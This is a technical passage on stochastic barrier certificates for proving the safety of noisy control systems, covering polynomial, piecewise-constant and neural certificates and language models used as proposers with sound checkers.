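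Anand and colleagues illustrate the gain with a system of seven states, labelled 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 6 and 10. It starts at 0.2, only state 10 is unsafe, and the true probability of staying safe is 0.99. From 0.2 the system moves to 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability, so its label rises on average. An ordinary linear certificate B must not rise on average, so it would have to slope downwards. But B must also be below 1 at the start and at least 1 at state 10, which requires an upward slope, so no such certificate exists. The linear function 0.1x + 0.01 is, however, a 3-inductive certificate with c = 0.02, and the paper uses it with η = 0.05 to prove a safety probability of at least 0.79. The function equals 0.03 at the start, so η can be lowered to 0.03, which raises the bound to 0.85.

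A large k loosens the bound, because the starting value η is counted k times. The method also cannot help with the car in normally distributed gusts, because that car is certain to fail eventually.

### Several simple functions in place of one

*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) splits the work among several functions B₀, …, B_ℓ of the same simple form. The idea comes from interpolation, a technique in hardware verification that proves a property through a chain of intermediate formulas. All functions must be nonnegative and at least 1 on the unsafe set, but only B₀ has to be at most η on the initial set. At every safe state,

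- E[B₍ᵢ₊₁₎(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ αᵢBᵢ(x) for each i below ℓ,
- E[B_ℓ(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ B_ℓ(x).

B₀ covers step 0, B₁ covers step 1, and so on. The last function covers all remaining steps and is the only one that has to be a supermartingale. With two functions, the probability of ever failing is at most η(1 + α₀), and with three it is at most η(1 + α₀ + α₀α₁).

The paper's main example is the system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.05w(t), where w(t) is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The state lies between 0 and 3 and starts between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe set runs from 1.6 to 1.9. The paper also tests a combined version, in which the last function only has to be k-inductive.

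| Certificate | Proved probability of never failing |
|---|---|
| One polynomial of degree 3 | 0.006 |
| One polynomial of degree 6 | 0.108 |
| One polynomial of degree 10 | 0.389 |
| Two cubics | 0.141 |
| Three cubics | 0.27 |
| Three cubics, the last one 2-inductive | 0.395 |
| Four cubics, the last one 3-inductive | 0.495 |

The true probability of failure is about 10⁻¹⁹, so even the best result in the table greatly understates the system's safety. The paper attributes the weak guarantees to reachable states that lie very close to the unsafe set, but the system jumps over that set. From the worst starting state, 2.3, the next state is 1.15 on average, which is nine standard deviations below the nearest unsafe state.

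The bound is loose because of the polynomial template. A good B must be at least 1 at x = 1.9 and close to 0 at x = 2, and low-degree polynomials cannot drop that fast without violating the certificate's conditions elsewhere. The pair of cubics avoids part of this problem. B₀ falls from 1 at x = 1.9 to 0.5 at x = 2, but it rises to about 149 at x = 0, where the system is heading, so it could not be a supermartingale by itself. It is only needed at the start, after which the much flatter B₁ replaces it.

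In the paper's two larger case studies, single polynomials up to degree eight failed. For a two-variable predator-prey model, two polynomials of degree five proved a safety probability of 0.856 in 14 seconds. For a four-variable model, three polynomials of degree six proved 0.9997 in about three and a half minutes. The combined version needed only degree five for the same result, but took 29 minutes. The analyst also has to choose the factors αᵢ, ℓ and k, in practice by trying many values.

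### The equation behind the conditions

Let v(x) be the exact probability that a system starting at x ever enters the unsafe set. This function satisfies

- v(x) = 1 at every unsafe state,
- v(x) = E[v(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] at every safe state,

because the risk now is the average of the risks one step later. Replacing both equals signs by ≥ and requiring v ≥ 0 gives the conditions for a barrier certificate with c = 0. Every function that satisfies them is an upper bound on the exact probability, and the exact probability satisfies them too. So if B may be any function at all, the conditions are *necessary and sufficient*: whenever the probability of ever failing is at most η from every initial state, a certificate proves it. For a finite horizon the time-varying conditions have the same property. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024)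 derives its conditions by relaxing equations of this kind.

Replacing the equals signs by ≤ should give lower bounds on the probability of failure. But the constant function v = 1 satisfies the reversed conditions for every system, including one that never fails. Wu and colleagues rule it out with a second, bounded function w such that

v(x) ≤ E[w(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] − w(x) at every safe state x.

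In a system that never fails, v = 1 would force w to rise by at least 1 at every step forever, which is impossible for a bounded function. More generally, if the process stays in the unsafe set once it enters, adding up the inequality over many steps shows that v(x(0)) is at most the long-run share of time spent there, which equals the probability of failure. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* gives conditions for the same kind of lower bound over a finite horizon in discrete time.

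An analyst can use a lower bound to work out how loose an upper bound can be. In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) computed both bounds for a gambler who wins £1 with probability 0.51 and loses £1 with probability 0.49. The gambler starts with £50 and wants to reach £100 before falling below £10. Using polynomials of degree two, they bounded the probability of success between 0.610 and 1. Using polynomials of degree five, they narrowed the range to between 0.807 and 0.880. The exact value, from the classical formula for this game, is 0.828.

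### What "complete" means

*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, from December 2025, compares five sets of conditions for a related task, in which a system must reach a target before it leaves the safe set. For example, a drone must deliver a parcel without hitting anything. All five are *sound* (everything they prove is true), but none is *complete* in general (able to prove everything that is true). The oldest approach requires a positive probability of staying safe forever, which rules out most systems with bell-curve noise, even those that reliably reach the target before leaving the safe set.

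Two of the five sets of conditions become complete if there is a single starting state and the probability to be proved is strictly below the true one. The comparison left open whether this also holds for a set of starting states. In *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, Xue (2026) reports that later work settled the question for closed and bounded sets, but with functions that may be discontinuous. Xue proves that polynomials are enough if the noise spreads the next state smoothly.

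Abate and colleagues use "complete" to mean that the proved probability can come as close to the true one as desired, and can match it exactly in systems with finitely many states. They show this for requirements that don't depend on any finite initial part of a run, and they bring many others into this form by adding memory to the state. In one example, a gambler with the same odds starts with £10 and goes broke with probability 0.6703. Their certificate covers amounts of money only up to some limit. It proves 0.62 with a limit of £50, 0.66 with £100 and 0.6702 with £200, but no finite limit gives the exact value.

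### Why a certificate can exist and stay out of reach

These theorems show that a suitable function exists in a very large class. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves the strongest of them for a finite horizon in continuous time. It shows that a time-varying polynomial certificate exists if the safe set is bounded and has a smooth boundary, the noise acts in every direction, and the true probability of failure is strictly below the limit to be proved. The proof starts from the exact probability of failure and raises it slightly, so that every condition holds with a margin. A polynomial can then approximate the raised function and its derivatives closely enough to satisfy the same conditions.

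The theorem does not give the degree of the polynomial. The analyst has to try one degree after another, and a failure at degree ten may mean that the system is too dangerous or that degree twelve would have worked. Each attempt also takes more computation than the last. By the formula in the interpolation paper, the number of unknowns for a system with six variables grows from roughly 800 at degree four to more than 200,000 at degree ten. In the experiments, Xue kept all coefficients between −100 and 100 for numerical stability, a restriction that the completeness theorem does not cover.

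Changing the template may not tighten the bound. In the December 2025 comparison, polynomial certificates of degree 8, 10 and 16 proved success probabilities of at least 0.15, 0.50 and 0.65 for one system with two variables. A search with small neural networks found no certificate for the same system. Abate and colleagues acknowledge that their practical strategy of raising the degree until time runs out is incomplete and may end with a trivial bound.

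## Computing a certificate from a known model

Guessing x²/4 was easy because the worked example has one variable and is symmetric about zero. For a drone with six variables, an analyst needs a computer to find B. The analyst chooses a template for B, such as all polynomials of degree four, without fixing the coefficients. The computer searches for coefficients and values of η and c that satisfy the four conditions and make η + cT as small as possible.

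At any single state, the conditions are linear in the unknown coefficients of B. For example, if B(x) = p₀ + p₁x + p₂x², then B(2) ≥ 1 means p₀ + 2p₁ + 4p₂ ≥ 1. The drift condition is also linear because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Computers routinely solve *linear programs*, optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints, even with millions of constraints. But a system has infinitely many states, and each one adds constraints. Computational methods differ mainly in how they reduce these to a finite number.

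### Sum-of-squares programming

A polynomial that is a sum of squares of polynomials can never be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1². *Sum-of-squares programming*, the method behind the stochastic certificates of 2004 and 2007, replaces the requirement "this polynomial is nonnegative at every state" with the stricter "this polynomial is a sum of squares". A computer can test the stricter requirement without checking individual states. The method requires a polynomial transition and sets described by polynomial inequalities, such as x² + y² ≤ 1 for a disc.

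The analyst must first remove the noise from the drift condition. Substituting the transition into B and multiplying out gives powers of x multiplied by powers of the noise w. Taking the expectation replaces each power of w with its average, called a *moment*. For normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the first four moments are 0, σ², 0 and 3σ⁴. The result is a polynomial in x alone, which can have degree dk if the transition has degree d and B has degree k. The same calculation works for other kinds of noise with known moments. *PRoTECT* (Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei, 2024) presents a free tool that accepts normal, uniform and exponential noise.

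Most of the conditions apply only on part of the state space. B must be at least 1 on the unsafe set, but if it were at least 1 everywhere, the bound would be useless. Suppose that the unsafe set consists of the states where h(x) ≥ 0. The analyst then requires that

B(x) − 1 − m(x)h(x)

be a sum of squares, where the *multiplier* m is another unknown sum of squares. At an unsafe state m(x)h(x) is at least 0, so B(x) is at least 1. At a safe state h(x) is negative, which leaves B free to fall below 1.

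The last step turns sums of squares into matrices. Let z be the vector of all monomials up to degree d, which for one variable and d = 2 is (1, x, x²). A polynomial of degree 2d is a sum of squares exactly when it equals zᵀQz for some *positive semidefinite* matrix Q, a symmetric matrix for which vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Comparing coefficients gives linear equations. In the example, the coefficient of x⁴ must equal Q₃₃, and that of x² must equal Q₂₂ + 2Q₁₃. The search becomes a *semidefinite program*, which has a linear objective, linear equations and matrices that must be positive semidefinite. Such programs are convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

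With two or more variables, some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, so a failed search does not prove that the template contains no certificate. The method also cannot handle products of two unknowns. The contraction condition, for instance, contains the product aB(x), so the analyst has to try several fixed values of a.

### The quadratic certificate, step by step

In the worked example the next state is 0.9x + w, where w has standard deviation 0.1. The system starts within 0.5 of zero, must stay within 2, and runs for 20 steps. Take the template B(x) = px² + r. A linear term would not help, because the average of B(x) and B(−x) is also a valid certificate and has no such term. Constants are enough as multipliers. Call them u for the unsafe set, v for the initial set and s for the safe set. The program minimises η + 20c over nonnegative u, v, s, η and c such that these four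 polynomials are sums of squares:

- px² + r,
- px² + r − 1 − u(x² − 4),
- η − px² − r − v(0.25 − x²),
- 0.19px² − 0.01p + c − s(4 − x²).

The last line is the drift condition. The expected next value of B is 0.81px² + 0.01p + r, and subtracting it from B(x) + c gives the terms before the multiplier.

A polynomial of the form αx² + β is a sum of squares exactly when α and β are both nonnegative. The best choice of multipliers is therefore u = v = p and s = 0, which leaves η = r + 0.25p and c = 0.01p. The computer then has to minimise r + 0.45p subject to r + 4p ≥ 1. The solution is p = 1/4 and r = 0, so the guess x²/4, with its bound of 0.1125, was the best possible quadratic. The multiplier u is essential here because with u = 0 the second polynomial would require r ≥ 1.

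### Size and numerical error

A polynomial of degree k in n variables has (n+k)!/(n!k!) coefficients. For six variables, that is 210 coefficients at degree four, 3,003 at degree eight and 18,564 at degree twelve. The matrices grow faster. A polynomial of degree eight in six variables needs a matrix Q with 210 rows and 22,155 different entries, and one of degree twelve needs 924 rows and 427,350 entries. In *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) ran such a search for a six-variable linear model of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. On a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, degree eight took 2.4 hours and degree twelve ran out of memory. Nonlinear systems need even larger matrices. If the transition is cubic, the drift condition for a certificate of degree eight has degree 24, and its matrix has 172 million different entries.

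Semidefinite solvers also work with rounded numbers, and the best certificate lies at the limit of what the conditions allow. For x⁴/16 in the worked example, the smallest valid c is about 0.00012607. If a solver returns 0.000126, the drift condition fails near |x| = 0.27 and the proof is invalid. A slightly larger c fixes this small case and barely weakens the guarantee, but in a polynomial with thousands of coefficients such an error is hard to notice. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) shows a false certificate that a solver produced this way, and warns that the error grows with the size of the matrices and the degree of the template.

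The usual remedy is to treat the solver's answer as a candidate and check it in exact arithmetic. *Pegasus* (2020), a tool that supplies certificates to a theorem prover, checks every polynomial it finds this way. *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) uses the fact that a symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when all its principal minors are nonnegative. These minors are the determinants of the matrices left after deleting some rows and the matching columns, and computing them takes only addition and multiplication. But their number doubles with each extra row, so a matrix with 210 rows needs another exact method, such as factorisation with fractions. Solving the whole program in exact arithmetic from the start works only for small problems, according to *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming*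 (2019).

### Results for polynomial certificates

PRoTECT searches several polynomial degrees in parallel and keeps the certificate with the best bound. Wooding and colleagues tested it over five steps on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard benchmark with two variables and a cubic transition. The guaranteed probability of safety was 0.02 when the program accepted any valid certificate, and 0.88 when it also minimised the bound on the probability of failure. Both searches took about 14 seconds. For a model of the temperature in three rooms, the program took 25 minutes to guarantee safety over three steps with a probability of 0.99.

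Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) report that their newer tool, *StochasticBarrier.jl*, ran 5 to 1,000 times faster than PRoTECT on their benchmarks and handled polynomials of much higher degree, up to 30.

Moving obstacles make the problem harder because the unsafe set changes from step to step. One solution is to add the obstacle's position to the state. This makes the unsafe set fixed, so an ordinary certificate applies, but every obstacle adds variables. Another is to use a time-varying certificate, with a separate function for each step. In their 2026 work on obstacles, Mazouz and colleagues compared the two on a quadrotor model with four variables and an obstacle moving in two dimensions, over ten steps. With the enlarged state, a polynomial of degree four gave no guarantee, and one of degree six guaranteed a safety probability of 0.21 after 15 minutes of computation. Time-varying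 polynomials of degree two guaranteed 0.95 in 12 minutes.

The time saving was much larger for the one-variable system x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + w(t), which drifts away from zero by itself. With a moving obstacle and ten steps, a single polynomial of degree 24 took more than three minutes to compute and guaranteed a safety probability of at least 0.54. Time-varying polynomials of degree four took 0.4 seconds and guaranteed at least 0.89.

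### Counterexample-guided synthesis

*Counterexample-guided synthesis* keeps the list of constraints finite by imposing the conditions only at selected states. One program proposes a B that satisfies the conditions at a few states. A second program searches the whole state space for a state where B violates a condition. If it finds one, it adds the conditions at that state to the list, and the first program proposes a new B. If it proves that no such state exists, B is a certificate.

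The worked example needs only one correction. Use the template px² + r again, with p and r nonnegative, and start by checking the unsafe set only at x = 3, the initial set only at x = 0 and the drift condition only at x = 1. One optimal proposal is B(x) = x²/9 with η = 0 and c = 0, which would mean that the system never fails. The search then finds three violations:

- At the unsafe state x = 2, B is only 0.44.
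- At the initial state x = 0.5, B is 0.028, which is more than η.
- At the safe state x = 0, B rises by 0.0011 on average, which is more than c.

With these three states on the list, the linear program returns x²/4 and the bound 0.1125. The second search finds no violation, so the loop ends.

The second program is often an *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. The analyst asks it for a state that violates the condition. The solver either finds such a state ("satisfiable") or proves that none exists ("unsatisfiable"). Some solvers may instead report only that a slightly loosened version of the question has a solution, which leaves the original question open, and any solver may run out of time.

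SMT solvers can handle functions other than polynomials, including some with sines and exponentials, so this method covers more systems than sum-of-squares programming. But the loop may never end, as Wooding and colleagues point out, because each new state may rule out only a small part of the remaining candidates. They compared PRoTECT with FOSSIL, a tool that uses counterexamples, on systems without noise. PRoTECT took 1.3 seconds and FOSSIL 27.5 on a system with four variables, but PRoTECT took 172 seconds and FOSSIL 21 on one with eight.

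### Piecewise-constant certificates

Polynomials of moderate degree cannot rise steeply around a small obstacle and stay low everywhere else. A *piecewise-constant certificate* can. The analyst cuts the safe set into K cells and gives B a constant value bᵢ on each cell i and the value 1 on the unsafe set. If pᵢⱼ is the probability of jumping from cell i to cell j and pᵢᵤ that of jumping from cell i into the unsafe set, the drift condition for cell i becomes

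pᵢ₁b₁ + pᵢ₂b₂ + … + pᵢₖbₖ + pᵢᵤ ≤ bᵢ + c.

The transition may be any function for which one can bound these probabilities, so it need not be a polynomial.

The jump probabilities depend on where in the cell the system is. The analyst therefore computes a lower and an upper limit for each of them, and the inequality must hold for every set of probabilities within these limits that adds up to 1, which is again an infinite list of constraints. Mazouz and colleagues make the list finite through linear programming duality, a theorem by which the maximum of one linear program equals the minimum of another. This lets them replace "the largest possible left side is at most bᵢ + c" with a few linear constraints on extra unknowns. The resulting linear program gives the best certificate for the partition exactly. For K cells, it has 2K² + 2K unknowns, or about 12.5 million for 2,500 cells, and the computing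 time grows with the sixth power of K.

A counterexample loop finds the same optimum faster. It keeps a short list of jump probabilities for each cell, computes the best values b₁, …, bₖ for that list, and then looks for the worst probabilities that the limits allow. Finding the worst probabilities only requires sorting the cells by their values of B. Each cell receives its minimum probability, and the rest goes to the cells with the highest values. The worst case always lies at one of finitely many corners of the allowed region, so the loop must end. With 2,500 cells, the single linear program took 48 minutes and the loop took a minute and a half. Gradient descent, which improves the values in many small steps, needs less memory and handles the largest partitions. It may stop short of the optimum, but the bound is valid wherever it stops.

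The table compares the piecewise-constant method with polynomial certificates for a horizon of ten steps. The times for the piecewise-constant method include computing the bounds on the jump probabilities.

| System | Piecewise-constant: proved safety probability | Cells, time | Polynomial: proved safety probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 variables | 0.992 | 64, under 0.1 s | 0.992 (degree 36) | 8 min |
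| The same with two small obstacles | 0.929 | 5,890, 5 min | 0.075 (degree 30) | 3 min |
| Wheeled robot, 4 variables | 0.998 | 2,400, 34 min | 0 (degree 4) | 91 min |
| Quadrotor, 6 variables | 0.912 | 46,656, 2.8 h | 0.900 (degree 8) | 2.4 h |
| Quadrotor, 8 variables | 0.56 | 128,000, 11.6 h | 0 (degree 2) | 4.1 h |

In simulation, the quadrotor with eight variables stayed safe about 95 percent of the time, far above the proved lower bound of 56 percent. The 128,000 cells divide each variable's range into little more than four intervals, so each cell covers very different situations.

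Mazouz and colleagues proved that as the cells shrink, the best piecewise-constant bound becomes at least as good as that of any continuous certificate satisfying the four conditions. But it need not approach the true probability, whereas the bound from the grid calculation does. With the same cells and the same limits on the jump probabilities, the grid bound is never looser, because the backward proof of η + cT applies cell by cell. A piecewise-constant certificate also loses the advantage of needing no cells, but it is a single function that anyone can check in one pass. It can also be used for design. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) finds a controller and its certificate together in one linear program.

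### Language models as proposers

Every method so far requires the analyst to choose a template, and experience helps greatly in choosing a good one. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, tested whether language models could make this choice. They collected 100 systems with one to eight variables, 68 of which also needed a controller. Their program shows the language model a similar solved problem, if there is one, and asks for a certificate. It tests the certificate at 5,000 random states and, if it passes, sends it to SMT solvers. If a condition fails, the program gives the language model the counterexample and asks for another certificate.

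With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. With the full loop, Claude solved 90 and ChatGPT-4o solved 46. Both models are now well behind the best available. The ten problems Claude still did not solve mostly combined trigonometric and exponential terms, and in some of them the solvers timed out on the proposed certificate.

One of the solved problems is a model of an electric motor whose state (x₁, x₂) moves to (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁) at each step. The program returned B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5. Three short calculations show that this B satisfies the deterministic conditions from the first section. B never increases, because x₁² + x₂² shrinks by a factor of 10,000 at every step. It is negative on the initial set, where x₁ reaches at most 0.4 and x₂ at most 0.55, so B is at most −0.0375. It is positive at unsafe states, where x₁ ≥ 0.45 and x₂ ≥ 0.6,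 so B is at least 0.0625.

Because of this difference between finding and checking, an unreliable proposer does no harm. Suppose that a language model gets 99 certificates out of 100 wrong. A sound checker, which never accepts a false statement, rejects all 99, and this wastes only computing time. Any certificate it accepts satisfies the conditions at every state. The safety theorem requires nothing else, so B can come from a language model, a semidefinite solver with rounding errors or a lucky guess.

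Trust in a certificate therefore depends entirely on the checker, and shortcuts there are dangerous. The BarrierBench program sometimes replaces functions such as the sine with polynomial approximations before the check, and a certificate for the approximate system may be false for the real one. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, October 2026) allows no such changes. Its program accepts a certificate only if every condition has either an "unsatisfiable" answer from an SMT solver or a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A language model also writes the Lean proofs, but it cannot alter the statement to be proved, and an audit rejects proofs that contain gaps or extra assumptions.

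On a benchmark of 105 safety and stability problems, the program verified certificates for 81, including 63 on the first attempt, without feedback. Of the 81 accepted certificates, SMT solvers alone could verify 59 and Lean alone could verify 64. The solvers handled every polynomial system, while Lean was most useful for functions such as the cosine. In one example, an SMT solver stopped after 30 seconds without resolving a condition containing a cosine, and the language model proved the condition in Lean on its third try.

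Cao and colleagues also rechecked the results of five older programs on the 51 problems that at least one of them could handle. Together, the older programs had verified certificates for 19 problems under their own rules, but only 11 of these passed the strict check. Of the other eight, four received the inconclusive answer about a loosened question and four failed a stricter sum-of-squares test. The new program verified 40 of the 51.

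Neither benchmark includes noise, so none of these certificates involves an expectation. For a polynomial system with known noise moments, the drift condition becomes an ordinary inequality that the same checkers can handle. A bad proposal, such as the constant function B = 1, could then pass the check and still be useless. If the checker is sound, a poor proposer can make the bound looser but not false.

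## When the controller, the model or the certificate is a neural network

In the examples so far, a short formula described how the system moves. In many machines, a neural network provides part of that description, and researchers also use neural networks as certificates. A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. This function is often the *ReLU*, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants. After training, the network is a fixed function, so the four barrier conditions apply unchanged. They are harder to check, though, because a network is generally not a polynomial and may bend in thousands of places.

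### Three places for a network

Suppose a neural network π controls a system whose physics is known. The next state is f(x, π(x), w), and the analyst must prove the drift condition for this combined function. The other three conditions concern only B and the sets, so the controller does not affect them. The controller adds no uncertainty, because the analyst knows all of its weights.

A network can instead serve as the model of the dynamics. Engineers record how a machine moves and train a network f̂ to predict the next state, often because they have no usable equations. The drift condition is then stated for f̂(x) + w, so proving it shows only that the model is safe. A safety claim about the machine also requires a proof that f̂ is close enough to the real dynamics.

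When B is a network, all four conditions involve it. Even B ≥ 0 needs a proof, unless the last layer can only produce positive numbers. But B only has to pass a sound check, like a certificate proposed by a language model, and does not have to approximate anything.

### Training a neural certificate

Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does its job and that the training program reduces in many small steps. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, use one loss term per barrier condition. In the notation used here, the terms are averages of

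- max(0, −B(x)) over sampled states,
- max(0, B(x) − η) over sampled initial states,
- max(0, 1 − B(x)) over sampled unsafe states,
- max(0, M(x) − B(x) − c) over sampled safe states, where M(x) is the average of B over several simulated next states.

Each term is zero where its condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. A certificate can have zero loss and still be useless, so Zhi and colleagues add a fifth term that pulls B towards the failure rate seen in simulation. The extra term tightened the proved bounds by up to 47.5 percent.

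A loss of zero on the samples proves nothing about the states between them. In the worked example, the next state is 0.9x + w, the noise w has standard deviation 0.1, the system starts within 0.5 of zero, and every state with |x| ≥ 2 is unsafe. Let B be 0 for |x| ≤ 1, rise linearly to 1 at |x| = 2, and stay at 1 beyond. Suppose training samples the states 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with a few hundred values of w for each. From 0 and 0.5, practically no sampled w is large enough to carry the system past 1, so B stays at 0. From 1.5, B falls by 0.15 on average. At the unsafe state 2.5, B is 1, as required. The loss is therefore zero with η = 0 and c = 0, and if the conditions held at every state with these values, the system would never fail. But at x = 1, between two of the samples, B rises by 0.0083 on average in one step, so c cannot be 0.

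More samples narrow the gaps but never close them. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) therefore describes a counterexample loop like the one in the previous section, in which a training program proposes the network and a solver that uses the full model checks it. In experiments by Zhi and colleagues, finding a certificate took three rounds on average, with about 1,800 counterexamples per round.

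### Proving the conditions between the samples

An SMT solver can do the proof if the network is small. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, put the practical limit at 20 to 30 neurons in two or three hidden layers. Larger networks call for *bound propagation*, which computes guaranteed output ranges of a network from ranges of its inputs, layer by layer. For the drift condition, the proof goes as follows:

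1. Cut the state space into cells, usually boxes.
2. For each cell, compute the range of the controller's output, and from it the range of next states before noise.
3. Cut the noise into ranges as well. For each one, compute the highest value that B can take at the next state.
4. Multiply these values by the probabilities of the noise ranges and add them up. The sum is an upper limit on the expected next value of B.
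5. Subtract the lowest value of B in the cell. If the result is at most c, the condition holds at every state in the cell.
6. Otherwise, split the cell and repeat the calculation on the parts.

A cell can fail because it contains a real violation or because the computed ranges are too wide. Splitting the cell helps only in the second case. To detect a real violation, the analyst computes a lower bound on the expected next value of B. If this bound exceeds B(x) + c at some state x, B is not a certificate. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses this calculation, with c = 0, to prove that a trained candidate is invalid.

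The simplest form of bound propagation carries an interval through each layer. A more precise form, *linear bound propagation*, encloses the output between two linear functions of the input. It takes more computation per cell but needs fewer cells, because its bounds reflect how the output varies with the state.

### A ReLU example by hand

Let the controller be the network

u(x) = 0.1·ReLU(−x) − 0.1·ReLU(x),

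and let the next state be x + u(x) + w. This simplifies to 0.9x + w, the system of the worked example, but bound propagation works through the layers and does not use the simplification. The function B from the training example is also a ReLU network:

B(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)).

Three conditions are easy to check. The input to the outer ReLU is at most 1, so B is never negative. On the initial set, x − 1 and −x − 1 both lie between −1.5 and −0.5, so both inner ReLUs give 0 and B is 0, which gives η = 0. For x ≥ 2, the term ReLU(x − 1) is at least 1, so the outer ReLU gives 0 and B is 1. The same holds for x ≤ −2 by symmetry.

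We first check the drift condition on the cell from 0 to 1. The controller's output there lies between −0.1 and 0, so interval arithmetic puts x + u(x) between −0.1 and 1. The true upper limit is 0.9. The interval bound is looser because it combines the largest x with the weakest steering, although the controller steers hardest at the largest x. The table shows the highest possible next value of B for each range of gusts.

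| Gust w | Probability | Cell 0 to 1, intervals | Cell 0.9 to 1, intervals | Cell 0 to 1, linear bounds on u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to 0 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.3413 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1359 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.0214 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.0013 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| beyond ±0.4 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit on the expected next value | | 0.068 | 0.023 | 0.018 |

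B is 0 throughout these cells, so the last row is also a limit on how much B can rise per step. A rise of 0.068 per step adds up to more than 1 over 20 steps, so the large cell fails and must be split. In the part from 0.9 to 1, the controller's output lies between −0.1 and −0.09, so x + u(x) is at most 0.91 and the limit falls to 0.023. Linear bounds do better without any split because they preserve the relation u(x) = −0.1x on the whole cell, which means x + u(x) is at most 0.9.

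Between 1 and 2, B increases with x, and intervals need cells as narrow as 0.01 to reach the same limit of 0.023. That takes a hundred cells for this region alone, even in an example with one variable. Setting c to 0.023 gives a proof for the two networks that the system fails within 20 steps with probability at most 0.47. Finer ranges for both states and gusts bring c down towards the true largest rise, 0.0083, and the bound towards 0.17. The quadratic x²/4 gave a bound of 0.1125, so a neural certificate this small has no advantage.

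### First results for stochastic systems

Mathiesen and colleagues (2022) trained neural barrier functions for known stochastic systems, using bound propagation both in training and to prove the functions valid. Their loss penalises the worst value B could take in a small box around each sample, which favours functions whose ranges are easy to bound. At first the training mainly lowers η + cT, and over 150 rounds the weight shifts towards satisfying the barrier conditions.

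For one system with two variables, they plotted guaranteed upper and lower bounds on B over a grid of 320 by 320, or 102,400 cells. A uniform grid wastes most of its cells on regions where coarse bounds would be enough. Their proof procedure therefore starts with a few large cells, halves each one along the variable that contributes most to the gap between the bounds, and drops cells that can no longer affect the result. They keep the bounds linear in the noise as well as in the state, so they need only the probability of each noise range and the average noise within it.

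All the certificates had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The table compares the proved safety probabilities with those of polynomial certificates.

| System | Neural certificate | Best polynomial certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 variables | 0.99997 | 0.99976 (degree 15) |
| Polynomial, 2 variables | 0.992 | 0.681 (degree 13) |
| Car model, 3 variables | 0.870 | 0 or no result |

The neural certificates took a few hours each, while the polynomials for the linear system took minutes. Mathiesen and colleagues set B to 0 outside the bounded region they study, so their bounds do not count a run that jumps straight out of that region as a failure.

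*Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) keeps B a polynomial of degree four and uses a neural network as the dynamics model. In each cell, two linear functions of x bound the network's output y. The drift condition must then hold for every x in the cell and every y between these bounds. Both restrictions are polynomial inequalities, so multipliers can handle them in the same way as the unsafe set, and the sum-of-squares program no longer contains the network itself.

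For a pendulum with two variables and a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, the method proved a safety probability of 0.995 with 120 cells in about five seconds. Using intervals instead of linear functions gave 0.468. For a deeper network, with five hidden layers of 64 neurons, the method proved only 0.492, even with 1,920 cells and six minutes of computing. For a cart balancing a pole, with four variables and one layer of 128 neurons, it proved 0.599 in 3.7 hours. The two largest systems each had a network with one layer of 512 neurons. The method proved nothing for the wheeled robot, which has five variables, and 0.088 for the double pendulum, which has six.

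These figures are weaker than they look, because the published values of c and the safety probability fit the formula only for a horizon of one step. With a c of 0.005, the pendulum's guarantee would fall to about 0.9 after 20 steps, and with a c of 0.385, the cart would have no guarantee after three steps. Mazouz and colleagues therefore add a second controller, which acts only in cells where B could rise too much. It cut c to 10⁻⁶ in every case with linear bounds that needed it.

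### Neural controllers in noisy systems

Zhi and colleagues study neural controllers that read noisy sensors. The controller receives x plus an error, so it may choose the wrong action even though the physics is known exactly. Their certificates have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. For a cart and pole with sensor errors of up to 0.01, they found no ordinary certificate proving that the system never fails, but they found a 2-inductive one, whose conditions extend two steps ahead. For larger errors, they prove probabilistic guarantees instead. The probabilities they report are averages over 10,000 random starting states, while the η in the barrier conditions applies to the worst starting state.

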